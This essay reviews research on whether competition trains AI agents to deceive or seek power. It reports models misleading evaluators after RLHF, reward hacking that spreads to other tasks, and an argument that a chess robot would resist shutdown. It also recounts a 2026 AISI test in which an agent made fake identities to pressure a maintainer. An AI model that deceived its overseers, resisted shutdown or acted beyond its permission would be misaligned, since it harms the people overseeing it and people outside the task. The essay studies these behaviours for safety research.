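The evidence on scarcity is more limited. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had 11 language models play a video game 30 times, with players fighting until one was left. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games, while an average player would win 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the other players where it was. Liang, who works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models, thought Claude's behaviour was a handicap in the game but better suited to most real jobs.

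All the models faced the same extreme scarcity, since only one could survive, yet Claude responded by trying to make friends. That counts against a simple rule that scarcity makes language models aggressive. But Liang didn't run a version in which more models could survive, so we can't tell whether less scarcity would have made Claude even friendlier or Grok less deadly.

Competition doesn't always stay hostile either. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) summarises a simulation by Dai and colleagues in which language-model agents first treated each other as opponents in a zero-sum game. As they interacted and saw how others responded, they learned to cooperate and formed a kind of social contract. The paper also cites work in which competing agents started cooperating without being told to. These agents adapted within the simulation, so their cooperation is no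 better evidence of lasting motives than the bidders' lies are.

A better test of scarcity would copy the apple experiments and vary only the supply. The vending-machine contests, as they stand, can't separate scarcity from rivalry, because a machine next door both takes some of the customers and responds to the model's prices.

### Does the conduct leave the game?

To test Ngo's prediction, researchers would have to train some language models on zero-sum games and others on cooperative ones, then compare how they behave outside the games. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a study.

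Parts of such a study exist. SPIRAL and GameSmith tested models on other tasks after competitive training, but measured only their reasoning. The 2024 bargaining experiment has cooperative and competitive versions, which would provide the training. El and Zou tested for dishonesty after training, but only in the market where each model had trained. They didn't check whether a model that had learned to sell watch cases would also mislead someone about its own mistakes.

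They cite a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues as a reason to look. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples could start to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. But those models learned from examples of bad conduct, and a model can win at noughts and crosses without seeing any.

A small laboratory could run the missing experiment. Researchers could train identical copies of one model on the same trading game, in which players hold private information and a program computes the score. One group would be rewarded for beating the other player, a second for the pair's joint profit, and a third would trade alone at fixed prices. After equal amounts of training, all three groups would do ordinary tasks in which lying earns no reward, such as reporting a failed calculation or returning an unused budget.

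It would also help to run the competitive game twice, once with bluffing and once with every card face up. If only the players who had learned to bluff became less honest at work, the cause would be practice at deceiving. If both groups became less honest, Ngo would have much better evidence that rivalry itself has a lasting effect on the players.

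## Deception and power-seeking without rivals

In such an experiment, the group that trades alone might be dishonest too. An agent with a goal may find power useful even without rivals, and a model may learn to mislead the person who scores its work.

### A chess robot and its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm unless people design it carefully. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to resist. More computers and energy would help it play, so it has a reason to take them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. It would also protect the goal itself, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess.

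The argument doesn't depend on the robot having chess opponents. A robot that wanted to count pebbles would have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Drexler's objection that a system can reason about long-term goals without having any also applies here, because Omohundro had in mind systems that act in the wider world and plan far ahead.

Rivals matter less in Omohundro's account. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, a penny to swap coffee for cocoa, and a penny to swap cocoa for tea. A trader could repeatedly take three pennies from them and leave them with the drink they started with. Competitors therefore push an agent towards consistent preferences, but only by exploiting flaws they have already found. Omohundro expected that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would also look for flaws that no competitor had exposed.

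However, rivalry could give an agent one motive it would otherwise lack, a desire for revenge, which is useless to an agent alone in the world. An agent with enemies may gain by making itself really want revenge and letting them know, since they will then hesitate to attack.

### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. In a small example of how it works, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a junction, where the agent can choose any of three other end states. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent collects at every step there.

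If the agent cares mainly about the long run, it should go to the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door three times in four. The exact distribution of rewards doesn't matter much. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door, which is the sense in which "most" goals favour that door.

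Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a state s, it is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the most that the agent can collect from s onwards, and the average runs over the possible goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience, with a reward t steps away counting γᵗ times as much as one now. In the example, the agent's power is ½ in the left end state, where it has to take whatever reward is there. At the junction it is ¾, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

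An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer the right door, because the junction is as likely as the left end state to have the higher reward. So the preference for keeping options open depends on how much the agent values later rewards.

The theorem extends the example to larger worlds. Suppose a path divides, and everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right. Then going right is best under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as going left. If the left path leads to shutdown, avoiding it is best for most goals. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a fixed "game over" screen and staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore best under most possible rewards, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual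 score.

The theorem is a partial answer to Zador and LeCun, who traced the survival instinct to natural selection. Its agents have no evolutionary history, yet most goals give them a reason to survive.

### From most goals to a trained system

More power isn't always worth having, even in these simple worlds. Suppose a large airport has flights to three cities and a small one has quicker flights to two of them. The large airport offers more options, but a traveller who is equally likely to want any of the three cities will do better at the small one two-thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same proportions.

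The theorem also covers only optimal policies, meaning plans that collect as much reward as possible, in worlds with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement that decision-makers be optimal, and covers many procedures that people can direct at different outcomes by changing a setting. But we can't infer from a result about most settings which one a developer's training will produce, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

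Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that values some power may likewise be unwilling to do serious harm to get more.

Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. In the example with two doors, putting 97 such states on the left would make the agent go left 97 times in 100. If this works, the danger is easy to fix. It might fail because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour. This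 is a good objection to reading the three-in-four figure as a forecast, but a weaker one to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't count states.

Turner has since warned against relying on the theorem. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post explaining the result, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The post treats reward as something the agent tries to maximise. In real training, an algorithm uses reward to reinforce actions the system has already taken, and the system may never learn to pursue reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". The theorem shows that power-seeking doesn't require a rival, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces it.

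### A judge with three minutes

Deception is easier to test than power-seeking, because researchers can compare what people believe with the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and reward the first model for answers that the second scores highly.

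In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to imitate, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

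The table shows how training changed the evaluators' judgements. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

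The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the first reading reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes and earned twice as much for a correct judgement, so they weren't careless. The rise was also widespread, with 71% of evaluators making more mistakes after this training.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but it fooled the evaluator.

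This counts as deception, but it needn't involve a plan to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. Perhaps the models didn't represent what they were doing as deceptive, or perhaps the detector had learned to recognise only one kind of bad behaviour.

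### Changing the score

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training, but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Both models became more accurate, and the number of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose far less than under the original rewards. The models had no rival in either version, so the difference came from the rewards.

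The result is less clear for reading than for programming. The new reading reward ignored the model's argument, so it didn't train the model to argue well. The model's arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators chose "unsure", which didn't count as approval. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect weaker persuasion rather than greater honesty. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether the program worked.

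The programming experiment also shows that exact scoring isn't always safe. Persuasion can't get a failing program past a test, but two easy tests miss many mistakes. The model learned to write programs that passed those tests and also misled people. Most useful work is harder to score than a chess game, where the whole purpose is to win by the rules and the result fully measures that.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that language models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved in ways their developers didn't want in other situations. This bears more directly on Ngo's fear than the misleading arguments do, because the misconduct spread beyond the tasks that had rewarded it. The models also had no rival to compete against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later work, argues that developers can no longer treat cheating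 as a collection of separate bugs, partly because large models can reason about how people evaluate them.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, warned of this kind of problem in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Wen and colleagues cite it for the worry that a method meant to keep AI under control might instead make people falsely believe they are in control. That danger would remain even if only one company were training a single model.

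### A maintainer under pressure

An incident in July 2026 involved deception outside a simulation. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models then took action against real people and organisations that AISI hadn't approved.

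In the best-known case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute called some of the agents' behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive". Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 unapproved actions across 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm to anyone.

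The agent wasn't competing with another attacker, though a careful maintainer did oppose it, as suppliers did in the vending-machine runs. The fake identities were useful because they could fool the maintainer, and the agent would have had the same reason to create them if no other attacker existed.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's first account, in which the institute said it could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's analysis up to then was mixed, though the institute said that the behaviour was possible.

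The incident shows that a model can try to deceive a real person to complete a task when it has no competitor to beat. It can't show where the behaviour came from, because outsiders don't know whether Mythos 5 ever trained against rivals, and AISI had asked for attacks.

### Rivals and judges together

The table sorts the main studies by whether the agent has a rival and whether its reward depends on someone it can mislead.

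| | Exact scoring | Persuadable judge |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | Wen and colleagues, full scoring: much smaller rise in misleading answers. Two easy tests: evaluators accepted 18 points more wrong programs. MacDiarmid and colleagues: cheating led to wider misalignment. | Wen and colleagues, reading: evaluators accepted about 24 points more wrong answers. Moloch's Bargain: nine of ten problems became more common. |
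| **Rival** | Signalling robots: misleading lights when unrelated robots bred individually. Apple games: more attacks when food was scarce. SPIRAL: reasoning measured, honesty not. | Evolving Deception: 3–16% more false claims after bidders revised their instructions. |

The top row has the best evidence on language models, which is enough to show that they can learn to mislead people without a rival. Comparisons along that row are also fairly reliable, because Wen and colleagues changed the reward but kept the models and tasks the same. Comparisons down a column are not, because the robots had tiny neural networks while the bidders were large language models, and a false claim in a bid is a different measure from a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts.

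The evidence in both cells of the bottom row is incomplete. With exact scoring, researchers measured how small simulated agents treated each other, but only in the world where the agents had trained. With a persuadable judge, the bidders changed their instructions but were not trained further. Neither result shows whether training against a rival makes a language model less honest in other work.

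Wen and colleagues' reading task would suit a direct test, because each question has two possible answers. A second model could argue for the other answer, and researchers could reward the winner according to either the evaluator's verdict or the answer key. It isn't obvious whether a rival would make a model more or less deceptive. The model might exaggerate more to win, but its opponent would gain by pointing out the exaggeration, which nobody in the original experiment had a reason to do.

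## Can the skills be kept and the motives removed?

Competition might make an agent more capable but also leave it with bad habits. An engineer could still use competition if later training removed the habits and kept the skills. People sometimes manage this. For example, a retired boxer may keep quick reflexes without wanting to hit anyone.

Ngo's ranking of four training regimes came with a plan that relied on separating skills from motives. An agent would train among competitors until it was competent enough, then move through the safer regimes and end with answering questions. The plan assumes that the main difficulty with the safer regimes is getting started, so an already capable agent would keep improving in them. It also assumes that dangerous motives from the competitive stage won't persist.

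### A head start from text

Ngo gave three reasons to expect a capable agent to keep improving in safer training regimes. People can make questions and limited tasks almost as hard as they like. An intelligent agent finds rare rewards more easily, so its trainers don't have to order the tasks as carefully. And an agent that has interacted with objects can connect words to them.

Ngo's example was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at about a year and a half but went on to write 12 books and earn a degree from Radcliffe College. Ngo thought she could learn from so little sensory input because evolution had already prepared her brain. But Keller could see and hear until then, so the example doesn't isolate what evolution contributed.

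Developers train language models in roughly the opposite order, with text first and rewards later, as Ngo noted in 2020. Starting with text has since proved much easier than the ranking implied. When its reward training began, R1-Zero could already answer some questions correctly, though it had never competed or explored a simulated world. A head start does seem to help, as Ngo expected, but R1-Zero got its head start from human writing, which removes most of the reason to begin with competition.

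The reversed order puts the riskier kinds of training last. Whether that is worse depends on which stage has the more lasting effect on motives. If early training sets lasting motives, as Ngo argues in *Multi-agent safety*, a little competition at the end should do limited harm, but Ngo's plan would fail because the competitive motives from early training would last. If later training easily replaces earlier motives, Ngo's plan could work, but ending with competition would be more dangerous. Ngo was very uncertain about this part of the plan.

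### Obedience during competitive training

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo suggests shaping an agent's motives during the competitive stage rather than afterwards. People, or characters standing in for them, would give the agent instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many of the instructions should conflict with what the agent already wants. For example, an agent that likes to collect berries might be told to throw them away, so that it couldn't earn the reward just by following its own desires.

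Commenters replied that an agent that already wants to survive and gather resources might obey people because it has learned that obeying helps it do both. If the simulation kills disobedient agents, the survivors may obey only to stay alive, and stop once they leave the simulation. One commenter pointed out that if agents obey a voice from the sky, a clever agent can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction in an unfamiliar format, including some genuine instructions from people.

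Ngo answered that an agent might start learning to be a chief executive 99% of the way through its training, but obedience training could start after only 20%, when its other motives would have had less time to develop. Trainers could also choose instructions that oppose those motives, which is much harder to do when training an agent for an executive's job. Ngo still agreed that the concern was real.

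Instructions to give up berries would catch an agent that grabs whatever it can. They would be less likely to catch one that plans ahead, because giving up a basket today may help it get control of the orchard later. Starting early is therefore the stronger part of Ngo's answer. If an agent learns to obey before it can make long plans, its obedience isn't yet part of such a plan, though it could still come to use obedience as a means to other goals when it learns to plan.

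Ngo later proposed making obedience useful by dividing the work between a planner and a worker. The planner would receive detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. The worker would share the planner's reward but see only the planner's short commands. If the worker trained with many planners whose instructions kept changing, it would always have a reason to listen. But it might learn to obey simulated planners without learning to obey people.

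### Foxes that lost their fear

An experiment on foxes offers some evidence that selection can remove hostility without removing skill. The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in the tame line bred in each generation. Researchers chose them by how they reacted to people, such as someone putting a gloved hand into the cage.

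After 45 years of this breeding, Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether fox kits could use human gestures. They reported in 2005 that the tame kits did as well as dog puppies and better than kits from a control line. Nobody had selected either line for this skill. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* gives the likely explanation that once animals are less afraid of people, they can use their existing social skills with them.

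Critics have since questioned how much the breeding changed the foxes. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) review the dispute in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. The experiment became famous for traits such as drooping ears and patchy coats, but some of these were already present in the farm foxes. The founding group was also small and unusually friendly, so some later traits may be due to its chance make-up. *Being a Dog* says the foxes came from a Canadian population that farmers had already bred for docility for more than 50 generations.

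Defenders reply that signs of domestication in farmed foxes are hardly evidence against the idea that domestication produces them. The researchers also occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit chance effects. The criticism weakens claims about ears and coats more than it weakens Hare's comparison with the control line. But it does mean that the experiment started with fairly docile animals, not wild ones, and made them tamer.

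The kits' success with gestures is also weak evidence about general intelligence. According to *Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution*, domesticated animals do better than their wild relatives on social problems but not on others. Part of the difference may come from upbringing. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* cites a study in which intensive socialisation and training reduced the gap between wolves and dogs. Domesticated animals also tend to have smaller brains, so tameness may come with some loss of other abilities. Unlike foxes and dogs, a capable AI system might also fake tameness to please the people selecting it.

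### How little training can overturn a motive

Language models allow a closer test of Ngo's worry about the chief executive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trade routes. They first trained some models on invented documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained the models to do the job on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship, so the examples did not favour either motive.

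In new cases where profit and the charter conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the job training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the correct answer was profitable but went against the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When they instead added the same number of cases where the correct answer followed the charter over profit, the other model's profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%.

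This is evidence against Ngo's view that a short period of training is unlikely to change a core motive. But here the motive changed after the later training included cases where it led to the wrong answer. A chief executive who secretly wants resources may rarely face such a case in training, since doing the job well usually brings in more of them. The result therefore supports Ngo's advice to give instructions that oppose the agent's motives. Motives can sometimes change without such conflict, though. When Baines and colleagues trained another model by reward, without letting it reason first, it came to choose profit slightly more often than the charter, though the two never conflicted in that training. A motive from years of simulated competition might also be harder to change than one that a model has only read about.

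The model that now put profit first still said in conversation, about as often as before, that it preferred following rules. Asking a model about its motives would therefore not have revealed the change, and could also fail to reveal a bad motive that had survived training.

Early exposure to bad behaviour may even make it easier to remove. Tice and colleagues found that their model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one. They suggest that the early examples may have given later training a clearer target. So far this is only a possible explanation for one result, but if competition had the same effect, that would favour Ngo's order of training.

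### Habits that return in familiar settings

Training can also make a habit disappear from ordinary tests without removing it everywhere. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which poison appeared only in fish dishes. When the poisoned recipes made up 20% of the total, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

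They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when they asked it to format its answers like code.

Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model that had first learned to write insecure code behaved well on ordinary questions. With the code format, 0.41% of its answers were harmful, about ten times the rate without it. The rate is still low, but it shows that developers should test for the old behavior in settings like the one where the model learned it. For an agent trained to compete, that might mean a salary negotiation or an auction.

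### Saying that it is only a game

Developers can also try to prevent a habit from spreading. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training instruction told the model to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already prompts the model to use Spanish, so training does less to change its general behaviour.

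In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained models with instructions to write code that passed only the given tests. The models cheated less afterwards without losing much of their ability. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

The method has also worked in training by reward, where models that discover how to cheat can learn to misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave a model coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. When told that cheating was acceptable on these problems, the model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Other researchers had earlier tried to reproduce this benefit and found none.

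Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating in training was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model defended this belief even in debates, but after learning to cheat it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 over several runs) than models that hadn't read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The beliefs the model expressed when questioned about its training were therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from that training.

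An inoculated model can still return to the old behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that one could give harmful answers when its instructions merely described it as a direct, honest assistant. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. In one test with reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard version of inoculation, but only 0.1% of the time after their version. They concluded that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment.

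Anthropic has used inoculation in training some of its Claude models. Developers could apply it to competitive training by telling a model that it is playing a game in which bluffing is allowed, as it is in poker. None of these experiments tested this, because the models learned their bad habits from examples or flawed tests, not from rivals.

### Cutting out the part that causes trouble

Ngo also suggested finding the part of an agent responsible for its goals, removing it, and letting the agent develop new goals in safer training. Researchers have tried something narrower in language models by blocking or removing patterns of internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one such pattern during training kept broad misalignment at 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the block. Removing the pattern from an already misaligned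 model worked less well, which suggests that preventing a bad disposition may be easier than removing it later. Blocking may only work temporarily, since *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that misalignment returned when training continued long enough.

A simpler approach is to stop training before misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that it usually appeared after models had almost finished learning their task, so stopping early could preserve the skill. But only two of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, and nobody knows whether hostility learned through competition would also appear late.

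Removing an unwanted trait can also weaken a wanted one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a temporary add-on that supplies the unwanted behaviour during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. The basic version strongly suppressed that behaviour, but the model kept less of the desired trait than it did with inoculation prompting. Skill and motive can therefore be only partly separable.

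### A rival that makes a model safer

Competition can also teach good behaviour directly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote requests to try to get harmful answers, and the defender had to respond safely. The attacker could also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Another model judged the results.

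In an idealised zero-sum version of this game, the judge gives a harmful answer a negative score and a refusal zero, so the defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing. If some request could make the defender answer harmfully, the attacker would choose it and the defender would score below zero. The defender would then do better by switching to refusal, so no such request can exist at a Nash equilibrium. But real training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee covers only what the judge recognises as harmful.

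In practice, four models that already had ordinary safety training became safer. On one test of disguised harmful requests, their rate of harmful answers fell by 33% to 60%. Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed set of attacks, adding the same kind of training to both to preserve conversational ability. Self-play gave better protection overall. Attackers trained against a fixed defender kept reusing one tactic, while those in self-play used a wider range, which gave the defender more to learn from.

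The improvement had some drawbacks. The models answered slightly fewer harmless requests on one test but slightly more on another. A Llama model also became worse at following ordinary instructions. Self-play by itself took nearly 50% longer than training on fixed attacks, although the difference almost disappeared when both methods included the additional training.

The gains also appeared with different judges, so they probably didn't come just from learning to score well with one judge. Competition helped here because the reward favoured a defender that was safe without refusing harmless requests. But the same model also practised manipulating its opponent, and the main tests, which covered safety and general ability, didn't measure whether that practice made it more manipulative in other work.
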